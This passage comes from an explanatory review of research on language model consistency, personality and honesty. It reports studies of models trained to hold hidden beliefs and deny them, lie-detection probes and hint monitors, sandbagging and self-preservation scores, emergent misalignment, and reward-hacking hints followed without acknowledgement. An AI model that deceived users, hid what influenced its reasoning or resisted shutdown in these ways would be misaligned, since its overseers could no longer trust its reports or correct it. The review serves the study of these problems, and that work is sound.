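If all lies had the same internal signature, a detector trained on one kind should recognise the others. Cooney and colleagues tested this with lies models told on instruction and lies they had learned through further training. For the trained lies, they built 13 models with hidden beliefs or habits. For example, one kind believed the user was female and used feminine grammar in French translations, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

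They trained three detectors on instructed lies. The Apollo probe reads a model's activations while the model answers. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector uses unusual patterns in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest. The ranking score is calculated as it was for the sycophancy probes. Guessing would score .50 on both measures.

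| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, instructed lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | .85 | .52 | .91 | .75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | .81 | .65 | .87 | .75 |
| Unrelated questions | .85 | .50 | .93 | .62 |

The ranking scores fell less than the accuracies. For example, the Apollo probe still tended to give trained lies higher deception scores than honest answers, but its threshold for classifying an answer as a lie no longer worked. Some of the signal therefore carries over, but not enough for a dependable detector.

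Training was not the only reason for the drop. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector also performed close to chance when Cooney and colleagues instructed a model to conceal the user's gender instead of training it to. The Did-You-Lie probe scored .85 on the instructed model, which suggests that training had changed the signal this probe relied on.

These failures do not prove that models have several separate ways of lying, because a detector may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive rather than lying itself. Some of the supposed lies may also not be lies. One model in an earlier set was trained to believe secretly that the user was female, but it still assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations, so it may never have firmly held the belief it was denying.

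Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by keeping only training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the written reasoning. A language model that read the reasoning detected the trained lies with a balanced accuracy of .82, but the selection had favoured lies that such a model could catch. Any method of confirming that a model secretly believes something is a kind of lie detector, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they already have some way to detect.

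## Do language models have stable personalities at all?

In the comparisons so far, each named model has counted as one individual, like each child in a psychologist's study of a summer camp. A person has one body and one memory, so it's clear what counts as the individual. With a language model, several things could count as the individual, and the same results can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which one researchers choose.

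### What plays the part of the person?

There are at least four candidates. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user writes to it.

| Individual | What stays the same | What counts as inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | The exact parameters | Different behaviour under any two prompts, including instructions to play different roles |
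| A released version | A product name and its default settings | Different behaviour for different users or tasks, or after an update under the same name |
| A version with a system prompt | The version and one business's instructions | Different behaviour within that business's service |
| A character in one conversation | The role the model has adopted | Departures from the role before the conversation ends |

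Suppose a bank and a games company use the same version of a model, one as a cautious adviser and the other as a reckless pirate. The weights look inconsistent because they produce both caution and recklessness, but each combination of version and system prompt may be steady. If the pirate starts to give sober financial advice, the character is no longer consistent, even though the advice may be typical of the weights.

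In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the same model's personality can look steady or erratic depending on the system around it. They gave a personality questionnaire to GPT-4o-mini alone and to CAMEL and AutoGen, two agent systems that run on GPT-4o-mini but add their own instructions and structure. They then told each one that it was in a particular place, such as a bar or a workplace. Conscientiousness scores, which can reach 60, typically fell by about 2 points for GPT-4o-mini alone, 4 to 6 for CAMEL and nearly 20 for AutoGen.

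Most of the faithfulness, sycophancy and honesty scores in earlier sections are for released versions with little or no system prompt. A company that adds its own instructions is in practice using a different individual and would need to repeat the tests.

### Characters that a prompt brings out

The persona selection view treats the character a model plays as the individual that has a personality. A base model, which is trained to predict text, can continue the writing of a surgeon, a swindler or a schoolchild. On this view, later training makes the helpful assistant the default character, and a prompt can strengthen that character or bring out another. If a model hides a professor's influence on its answer but admits to using a leaked answer key, the two prompts may have brought out characters with different standards of candour.

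If a character governs a model's behaviour, telling the model to adopt one should change what it does as well as how it describes itself. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable on a questionnaire. Agreeable people tend to conform, but the instruction had little or no consistent effect on whether the models dropped their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Telling the models to show strong self-control also changed their questionnaire answers, but it did not reliably change how many cards they turned over in a gambling game.

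A defender of persona selection could reply that a few adjectives bring out a character only weakly. That may be true, but the defender could also explain almost any inconsistency afterwards by supposing that a different character had taken over. The view predicts behaviour only if there is a way to identify the active character beforehand.

### Identity as a state

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that identity is a state that a situation brings out. They write about simulated people, the artificial respondents that companies use to pretest surveys and advertisements, but the same idea could apply to a chatbot's own character. In one of their examples, a resident ignores a flood warning texted by the city but leaves at once when a neighbour knocks. A fixed profile that says "distrusts authorities" would predict that no warning could work. They therefore describe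 behaviour as:

behaviour = f(stable attributes, active identity, situation) + noise

They prove that a simulation with a fixed profile cannot reproduce the part of a person's response that is peculiar to that person in that situation. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that whoever writes the profile knows nothing about these peculiar responses beyond what the person's general type and demographics reveal. Otherwise, a fixed profile could say that a resident distrusts officials but trusts neighbours, which is an if-then profile in words. The proof also allows a fixed system's output to depend on the combination of its profile and the situation, so it is no reason to doubt that a model with fixed weights can have a stable if-then profile of its own.

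Harry and Feng's alternative, in which the situation selects one of several identities for the model to act out, has not worked much better so far. They tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States about advertisements for clinical trials. In the survey, an advertisement about managing blood pressure did better among people who were neutral about the healthcare system than among those who trusted it or those who distrusted it. Harry and Feng checked whether their simulations matched the direction of six such effects. The changing identities matched two and a fixed profile matched five, while guessing would match three on average. The fixed profile matched none after they added one sentence to it about the advertisement's theme. The simulated people seem to have responded more to the wording of the prompt than to any identity.

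### How much do people vary from one context to another?

Harry and Feng cite *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), which found that what people's writing expresses varies more within each person than between people. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, Harry, Ngong and colleagues took three posts from three different communities. They extracted features of each post by matching words against dictionaries and by using a language model. GPT-4o then filled in questionnaires on 26 traits, values and attitudes as if it were the author. Differences within each user accounted for 72% to 74% of the variation in the scores.

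Even this is too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because an average of three posts depends partly on chance. If users did not differ at all, their three-post averages would still vary, with a third of the variance of single posts. The method divides the variance of the averages by the sum of that variance and the variance within users, so for identical users it would give a share of (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1), or 25%. The shares for individual scales were barely higher, from 25% to 31%. When Harry and Feng corrected for the problem, the average share between users for five major traits was about 1%.

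This doesn't show that people have almost no personality, because the share within users also includes scoring errors, which appear to be large. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only .06 on average. Harry and colleagues argue against noise as the explanation because the shares were so similar across 26 scales, but a statistical floor common to all the scales would produce the same similarity. Fleeson found stable differences between people by averaging many ratings, but three Reddit posts probably contain too little information about a person to detect them.

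Context had some effect. For example, posts in a community about suicide expressed more neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and distress. But when the researchers subtracted each community's average from the scores, the share of variation within users hardly changed. Most of that variation therefore came from something other than a shared response to the community, and noise may account for much of it.

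Harry and colleagues also concluded that language models are blind to a person's psychological state. They gave three models 127 questions, either alone or with one of six profiles, such as "distressed and vulnerable" or "driven and assertive". Adding a profile changed the meaning of the answers by about 21% on average, and the size of the change hardly depended on the profile. However, two answers can be equally far from the original and still differ from each other. Answers under the two most similar profiles scored 0.83 on a similarity scale where identical answers score 1. The prompt also told the models to be the person described, so the experiment tests acting ability more than how a model responds to a distressed user.

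Harry and Feng provide better evidence that simulated people vary too little. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the Reddit users from fixed profiles, 91% of the variation in its ratings was between users, and 80% was when the prompt also named the community. For real users, the figure was 1%. Scoring errors exaggerate this contrast, because the model gave its ratings directly and so had no such errors. Even so, a character set by a prompt can describe itself in much the same way in very different settings.

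### Steady answers and unpredictable behaviour

Training a model to follow instructions also makes its description of itself more consistent. Han and colleagues gave six base models and their instruction-trained versions questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each model answered every item 27 times, under three prompts and three randomness settings. Instruction training reduced the variability of the answers by 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation. The trained models also described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic.

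These descriptions predicted behaviour poorly. The researchers measured risk-taking, social bias, sycophancy and two aspects of how well the models' confidence matched their knowledge. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among the 12 models, only Qwen3-235B clearly beat chance, with 82% of its links in that direction.

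Han and colleagues call this a dissociation between what models say about themselves and what they do, but their results allow another reading. If there were no real links, about 5% would be significant by chance, so the 24% they found may mean that some models connect self-description and behaviour in ways that people do not. When the researchers analysed each model separately, they were comparing small fluctuations in its answers with fluctuations in its behaviour, and steadier answers leave less to compare. To test for a trait directly, researchers would check whether models that report more self-control take fewer risks than other models, but 12 models are too few to answer that with confidence.

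Language models answer questionnaires consistently only under some conditions. Yu and colleagues found little variation when they repeated a questionnaire in a neutral setting. But *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores varied more than people's when both took the same questionnaires repeatedly, and that rewording the items affected models more. Memory may explain part of the difference on retests, since people can recall their earlier answers and a model in a new conversation cannot, but it would not explain why rewording affects models more.

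The opinions that models express can depend just as much on the form of the conversation. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had simulated users discuss 38 contested topics with 13 assistants. When the users asked directly for an opinion, the median assistant took the user's side on 50% of topics. When the users argued their side without asking for an opinion, this rose to 79%, and most of the assistants that had seemed to hold their own views mirrored the user.

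### Relevant and irrelevant changes of context

A change in behaviour is a sign of inconsistency only if the situation gives no good reason for it. Yu and colleagues tested four models and the two agent systems in 12 contexts, collecting 39,240 trait scores. Six of the contexts were places and six were life events. Divorce and unemployment caused the largest shifts, but the prompts told the models to take the context into account. A model that reports more anxiety after reading that it has lost its job may be playing the part well, and the questionnaire cannot show whether it would act differently.

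Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ruled out this excuse in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by changing something that should not matter, like the psychologists who left a dime in a telephone booth. They collected 60 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant texts and images, such as descriptions of a picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before moral questions. In one set of questions, a model chose between two actions. The easy cases had an obvious right choice, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run.

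Adding unpleasant text lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral action in the easy cases by more than 30%, but adding pleasant or neutral text lowered it too. Across the models, the largest average drop from neutral to unpleasant text was a little over 10%. Much of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from adding text, whatever its mood.

Models also differed in how susceptible they were to mood. Qwen3-4B was over 15% more likely to call other people's actions wrong after an unpleasant text than after a neutral one, while GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect on the same questions. The other three models have only three or four billion parameters, so larger models may be less easily swayed than these results suggest.

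### Features that affect many situations

Researchers have also looked inside models for something that connects behaviour in different situations. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each of the Big Five traits. The two reactions in each pair were to the same situation, but one showed a high level of the trait and the other a low level. They then identified the features that distinguished the two using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

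The feature chosen for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. Rewording all the reactions changed these counts to 349 and 20, so the feature did not depend on particular words. The feature for openness was less distinctive. It was active in 234 of the open reactions and 102 of the others before rewording, and in 208 and 113 afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues then used these features to steer the model towards either end of each trait. In separate, varied situations where a user needed advice, steering shifted the model's choices in both directions while its answers stayed coherent. Steering also changed the model's performance on social tasks, with benefits and drawbacks that resemble those of the same traits in people.

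This is evidence that researchers can use one internal feature to influence a model's choices in many situations. It does not show that the model behaves consistently without steering. A drink might make someone more talkative both at work and at parties, even if they are much quieter at work when sober. Similarly, the feature might normally be active in some situations and inactive in others. To find out, researchers could measure its activity without steering in each situation and check whether it predicts the model's choices there. To show a trait, they would also need to compare several models.

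Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs in *Beyond Static Personas* that a model represents the same trait differently in different situations. They told two models, each with about eight billion parameters, to answer questions as people with opposite personalities, and looked for neurons, small units within the network, that were active at different rates depending on the personality. The set of neurons they found changed with the topic. In a simplified map of the neurons' activity, the largest gap between two topics for one trait was about as wide as the gap between two different traits. But different questions on the same topic produced similar patterns.

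We would expect this inside a model with if-then profiles, but it is indirect evidence of them. Questions on one topic would produce similar activity even without any link to personality, because they share vocabulary and subject matter. Wei and colleagues also used a statistical method for finding the differences that best separate topics, so some grouping was likely.

### Alone and in a team

The strongest evidence from behaviour rather than questionnaires comes from giving the same model the same job alone and in a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked five Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the models had to choose how much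 safety to give up. In one condition, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

Programs written by teams usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the models built a news recommender and had to trade page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. How much safety a model lost in a team on one task was therefore a poor predictor of how much it lost on the other.

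On the sepsis task, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Much of this gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these steps, the gap shrank to about 4 points. The same pattern appeared on the recommender task, but it explained less of the gap there.

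These results could occur without any change in the agents' dispositions. An agent that always keeps to its assignment will check the whole program when assigned all of it, and only one module when assigned just that module. Such an agent follows its assignment consistently but protects patients only some of the time. Which description is more useful depends on whether the evaluator wants to predict what one agent will do or whether the finished program will be safe.

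Most fixes for the teams, including reviews by other agents and a group chat, did not work reliably. The best fix made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and had the manager write down the safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams' safety scores back to the level of single agents. On the recommender task, it brought them within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6. All five models are from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently to working in teams.

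## Does one general factor lie behind good behaviour?

The strongest evidence that language models have traits comes from testing many models on many kinds of behaviour. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine companies on 37 behaviours, using 904 scenarios. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. Petrova and Burden conclude that a general factor underlies good behaviour, much as many psychologists attribute success on very different mental tests to a general factor of intelligence.

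The 37 behaviours include honesty, sycophancy and lying by omission, but not the faithfulness of written reasoning. The finding still matters for transparency because, if good behaviour has a single source, a transparent model should also tend to be honest and hard to manipulate, and a developer who improves one of these qualities might improve them all.

### Finding the factor

The scenarios put models under pressure, often over several turns. In one, a user wants help with a pitch for a subscription business that spends $150 to win each customer and earns $60 before the customer leaves. If the model points out the loss, the user replies that WeWork and Uber lost money too, and then mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. To do well, the model has to keep saying that losing $90 per customer is a fundamental problem. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (failure)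 to 5 (exemplary).

Petrova and Burden looked for a common factor with principal component analysis. They first rescaled the scores so that each behaviour had a variance of 1 across the 24 models, making the total variance 37 for the 37 behaviours. The first component is the weighted combination of behaviours that captures the most variation between models. It had a variance of 22.28, or 60.2% of the total. The second component captured only 7.8%.

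A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the first component, and its square is the share of that behaviour's variance that the component explains. The table shows six of the 37 behaviours. A high score always means good conduct, so a high score for sycophancy means the model resists it.

| Behaviour | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | .963 | 93% |
| Sycophancy | .885 | 78% |
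| Honesty | .873 | 76% |
| Lying by omission | .689 | 47% |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | .232 | 5% |
| Self-preservation | -.113 | 1% |

Sandbagging probably has a low loading because nearly every model scored close to 5 on it, which left few differences to explain. Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But a model earns a high score by supporting a switch that can shut it down, so a negative loading means that better-behaved models supported the switch slightly less. With 24 models, the loading's 95% confidence interval runs from about -.5 to .3, so it is too close to zero to establish either claim.

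### How much does an alpha of .978 show?

Petrova and Burden also report a Cronbach's alpha of .978. Alpha measures the internal consistency of a set of tests, and values above .9 usually count as excellent. When all the tests are on the same scale, the Spearman-Brown formula gives alpha from the number of tests and their average correlation. The 37 behaviours had an average correlation of .54, so alpha is (37 × .54) ÷ (1 + 36 × .54), or .98. With this many tests, alpha would be high even if the behaviours were only weakly correlated.

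| Average correlation | Alpha for 37 tests | Variance shared by two tests |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | .80 | 1% |
| .20 | .90 | 4% |
| .54 | .98 | 29% |
| .80 | .99 | 64% |

Thirty-seven tests that correlated as weakly as Hartshorne and May's tests of schoolchildren would have a Cronbach's alpha of .90. Alpha can also be high when there are two factors. If 18 behaviours correlated at .54 with one another, another 19 did the same, and the two groups were unrelated, alpha would still be .93.

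Principal component analysis is a better test because it would show two large components in that case. But the size of the first component also depends largely on the average correlation. If 37 measures correlate at .54 on average, the first component must account for at least 55% of the variance. So the 60.2%, the .54 and the .978 are mostly the same evidence reported in three ways.

A correlation of .54 is still large, far higher than the .14 between hints in Young's experiment or the weak correlations between sycophancy tests. If half the models pass each of two tests, a correlation of .54 means that 77% of those that pass the first also pass the second, compared with 23% of those that fail the first. But one behaviour typically explains only about 29% of the variance in another, so someone who knows how honest a model is can still be badly wrong about how well it protects users' privacy.

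Averaging also raised the correlation, as Epstein's argument predicts, because each behaviour's score combines about 24 scenarios. If scenarios correlate equally whether they test the same behaviour or different ones, a correlation of about .05 between single scenarios is enough to produce .54 between the averages. If scenarios about the same behaviour correlate at .20, those about different behaviours must correlate at about .13 to produce the same result. A general score could therefore predict other averages well but predict poorly what a model will do in the next conversation.

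### Other sources of the correlation

More capable models may behave better in these tests for reasons unrelated to their values. For instance, a model must notice manipulation to resist it. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises results from many benchmarks, the general factor correlated at .72 with capability. That leaves about half of the factor's variance unexplained, though with only 19 models the true correlation could plausibly be from about .4 to .9. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, controlling for capability would lower the average correlation between behaviours from .54 to about .36.

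The judge may also have contributed to the general factor. People who form a good general impression of someone tend to rate them highly on everything, and a model that judges other models may do the same. Petrova and Burden checked Claude Opus 4.5's ratings against those of human raters on 50 conversations and found a correlation of .84. Judge models from OpenAI and Google also largely agreed with Opus 4.5. They rated Claude models above the others by about the same margin, so favouritism is unlikely to explain Claude's higher ratings.

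However, the judge and the human raters could agree on scores because they share a general impression. When Petrova and Burden compared the specific faults that each had identified, the overlap was only .11, where 1 is a perfect match. People and the judge often reached the same verdict for different reasons. Using a different judge to score each behaviour would show how much of the correlation depends on a single judge's impressions.

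Training is perhaps the most important alternative explanation. A company that works hard to reduce deception probably also works on privacy, manipulation and sycophancy. The 24 models are not independent cases, since OpenAI, Google and Alibaba contributed four each. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41. Suppose that half the models come from careful companies and half from careless ones, and that the behaviours are unrelated within each half. If the careful half scores 2.2 standard deviations higher on every behaviour, that difference alone produces a correlation of .54 between behaviours.

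Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training could explain their result. A general factor produced this way would still help a customer choose between existing models. But it would reflect how companies divide their effort, and it might disappear if one of them began to concentrate on a single virtue.

The number of models also limits how many factors the analysis could find. In random data with 24 models and 37 behaviours, the first component can explain about 14% of the variance. A real but smaller second factor, such as one for candour, could easily be mistaken for noise.

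### A factor across models is not consistency within one

Even a perfect general factor would not mean that any one model scores equally well on every behaviour. GPT-4o scored 3.69 overall but 1.67 on privacy protection. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored 5.00 on privacy protection but 3.36 on attacks in which someone else writes the opening of the model's reply. The analysis could not have detected this clear failure of level consistency because it first puts every behaviour on a common scale. The general factor is therefore evidence only of rank-order consistency.

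A correlation across models is also a poor guide to what happens when one model changes, as the sycophancy results showed. Petrova and Burden suggest that because the behaviours go together, training a model on one may improve the others, but an experiment is needed to test that.

### Changing one trait and measuring the rest

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, ran such an experiment with 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking and care for the user. They pushed a model towards one trait at a time and measured what happened to all of them. They used three models and four methods:

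- an instruction in the system prompt
- eight example answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights, on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait

Spillover here means a change in any trait other than the target. Across the 237 runs that successfully changed the target, the average spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the target. This figure counts changes for the worse as well as for the better, so it does not mean that a quarter of any improvement carries over to other traits.

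Some of the changes for the worse are hard to reconcile with a general factor of good behaviour. Fine-tuning the models to be cooperative raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and lowered their care for the user by 0.52. Fine-tuning on rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57. The effects were also often one-way. Training a model to be spiteful made it much more willing to help with harmful requests, but training it to be narcissistic or power-seeking hardly made it more spiteful.

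When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned different models on the same trait, the models' spillover patterns had a rank correlation of .71. The correlation was .83 for system prompts, .63 for reinforcement learning and .54 for examples in the prompt. This suggests that traits are connected in much the same way in different models. However, part of the agreement may come from the materials, because the models learned from the same example answers, and an answer written to show cooperation may also happen to show obedience.

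The spillover from one trait to others depended on the training method as well as the trait. In the same model, spillover from fine-tuning correlated at only .42 with spillover from reinforcement learning. If fixed links between traits fully explained spillover, the method used to change the target trait should make little difference.

Much of the spillover from fine-tuning also had little to do with the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues could predict it fairly well (.58) just by assuming that a trait would change by the average amount it had changed when they trained the same model on other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, these general shifts were toward the base model, as though almost any new training undid some of the assistant's earlier training. A developer could mistake this effect for a connection between two traits.

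To look for underlying factors, Hunter and colleagues treated each altered copy of a model as a separate individual, which gave them 73 to 89 individuals per model. Three factors accounted for about half the variation in 19 of the traits, and all three appeared in every model:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, power-seeking, appetite for risk and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to punitiveness and spite
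- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

Sycophancy and honesty therefore belong to different factors in Hunter and colleagues' analysis, although both load heavily on Petrova and Burden's single factor. This does not rule out a general factor, because Hunter and colleagues used a method that keeps factors uncorrelated and tends to divide any general factor among them. Self-preservation did not fit any of their three factors or Petrova and Burden's single one. Since the two studies used different models, judges and methods, this exception may be more reliable than the general factor itself.

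### Broad damage from narrow training

Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow field begins to misbehave in others, is sometimes a more dramatic example of spillover. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. On prompts about subjects such as crime and stereotypes, the models' average harmfulness rose from .07 to .71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code raised it only to .39. Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, so these figures describe the models at their worst.

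Wrong trivia answers contain no insults or dangerous advice, so something in the models must connect wrong answers with harmfulness. Further training on correct trivia answers only partly reversed the effect, lowering harmfulness to .43, still well above its starting level.

Narrow training can also make a model less honest, but not in every scenario. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either good or bad answers and then tested it on three types of scenario from the MASK benchmark. In disinformation scenarios, the model trained on insecure code had an honesty score of 36.8, compared with 71.2 for the model trained on normal code. In provided-facts scenarios, the model trained on wrong mathematics scored 34.3, compared with 56.9 for the model trained on correct mathematics, but it scored higher than that model in disinformation scenarios.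 If honesty were a general factor, we would expect it to score lower in both.

### Does learning to admit one hint carry over to others?

The closest experiment for transparency itself is to train a model to acknowledge some hints and test it on others. If reasoning transparency is a trait, or can become one, the training should carry over to the other hints. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using Llama 3.1 8B and seven hints. They trained the model on two of them, a black square beside an option and an earlier answer attributed to the model. They took cases in which one of these two hints had changed the model's answer without being acknowledged, had Claude write new reasoning that admitted the influence, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

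The model's acknowledgement rate rose from 1% to 54% for the two trained hints and from 8% to 43% for the five untrained hints, including a professor's opinion and metadata. The gain on the untrained hints was about two thirds of the gain on the trained ones, so the model had not just learned a narrow habit of mentioning black squares.

Turpin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following hints to wrong answers, as a flawed training process might do by accident. The model soon followed them almost every time, and it acknowledged the five hints in 94% of the cases where they influenced its answer. A copy that had not first been trained to acknowledge hints did so in only 11%. Early training can therefore affect how openly a model exploits hints it later learns to use.

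Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, obtained similar results with larger models. They trained models to write reasoning from which a monitor could tell whether the answer would change if the hint were removed. Their score rewards a monitor for catching influenced answers and for not raising false alarms:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

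A monitor that catches 64% of influenced answers and clears 81% of the others scores √(.64 × .81), or 72%. After Qwen3-235B was trained on six hints, its score on six hints left out of training rose from 35% to 70%.

All those hints pointed towards an answer. Hase and Potts also tried hints that pointed away from one, such as a comment in the prompt marking an option as incorrect. With these, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. They suspect that models handle negation poorly. The model had learned to mention hints that led it to choose an option but not hints that led it to reject one, though a reader might have expected these to be the same skill.

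Hase and Potts also separately trained models to write reasoning that would help a monitor predict their answers to related questions, such as the same question with "most" changed to "least". This training improved prediction by only about two points, and they saw no transfer between it and the training with hints. In that respect, the two trained behaviours resemble the local traits that Doris attributes to people.

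Perhaps transparency would generalise further if the training were more varied. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds odd behaviour in models' replies to mostly real user prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

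Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such cases to train two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although the training did not target hints. This is the widest transfer in any of these experiments.

The ability that transferred is somewhat different, though, because the models answered a direct question after the event, whereas a model with a transparent chain of thought volunteers the information as it reasons. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the larger one correctly attributed its answers to hints 68% of the time, up from 59%, and the smaller one did not improve. In a further test, another model trained on the same data about the first model predicted the first model's behaviour as well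 as the first model did. The models seem to have acquired knowledge of how a model behaves, which another model can also acquire, more than a disposition to disclose.

### Resisting hints and admitting them

Developers can also train a model to ignore hints, so that it would have no influence to admit. The usual method, consistency training, teaches a model to give the same answer with or without a hint. According to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), training against one source of bias also reduced biased reasoning from eight others, which suggests a general tendency to resist irrelevant influences.

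In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) later found weaker transfer when they applied four versions of the method to two small models. All four versions made the models less likely to follow the hint used in training, but they usually had less effect on five other kinds of hint, and one version hardly changed how Llama 3.1 8B responded to those. The models answered with only a letter, so this does not directly contradict the earlier result about written reasoning.

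A hint's position in the prompt could matter as much as its content. In training, the hint always came before the question. One version of the training removed 82% of the influence of misleading hints on Llama when they came before the answer options, but only 17% when equally strong hints came after them. Training also reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The models had learned to give less weight to text in a certain place without judging whether it deserved weight.

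The same experiment did find a mechanism shared by different hints. A few attention heads, which carry information between places in the text, transmitted most of the remaining influence of both trained and untrained hints. Resetting these heads to their state without a hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. A model can therefore have a common mechanism and still behave very differently across situations.

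Turpin and colleagues found that two desirable behaviours, resisting a hint and admitting its influence, did not improve together, although they should if one general factor lies behind both. Consistency training on two hints reduced how often their model followed the other five from 10% of cases to 2.5%, but it also reduced how often the model acknowledged those hints from 8% to 4%. After reinforcement learning taught the model to follow hints again, it did so almost every time and acknowledged them in only 1% of cases.

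## When can one number describe a model, and what should be reported otherwise?

One number describes a model well if the model would score about the same in the other situations that matter to the reader. Educational testers check this with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Classical test theory combines all measurement error in a single term. Generalizability theory instead divides it by source, such as raters, test items and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. An evaluator can then estimate how well a score would generalize to new raters, items or occasions.

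### Splitting scores into their parts

For faithfulness rates, the division is:

score = overall average + model effect + hint effect + interaction + noise

The table gives invented rates for three models.

| | Leaked answer key | Professor's opinion | Own earlier answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Model C | 50% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
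| Average | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

Model A's average is 10 points above the overall average, and the average for leaked keys is 20 points above it. Subtracting the overall average and both differences from A's 90% on leaked keys leaves 10 points. The same calculation for every score leaves +10, 0 and -10 for A, -10, 0 and +10 for B, and all zeros for C.

1. The squared leftovers add up to 400. Dividing by 4, the number of leftovers that are free to vary in a table of this size, gives a leftover variance of 100.
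2. The three model averages have a variance of 300. Each is an average over three hints, so a third of the leftover variance (33) is mixed into it. Subtracting this leaves 267 for models.
3. The three hint averages have a variance of 400, and the same subtraction leaves 367 for hints.

How dependable a score is depends on whether we want to rank the models or state their levels. For an average over k hints:

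reliability for ranking = model variance ÷ (model variance + leftover variance ÷ k)

reliability for level = model variance ÷ (model variance + hint variance ÷ k + leftover variance ÷ k)

The first formula omits the hint variance because a hint that lowers every model's rate by 20 points does not change the models' ranking.

| Hints in the average | Ranking | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .73 | .36 |
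| 3 | .89 | .63 |
| 10 | .96 | .85 |

One hint is therefore enough to rank these models fairly well, but not to tell how often any of them acknowledges an influence. Even with three hints, a model's average would typically be about 12 points off its average over all hints of the same kind.

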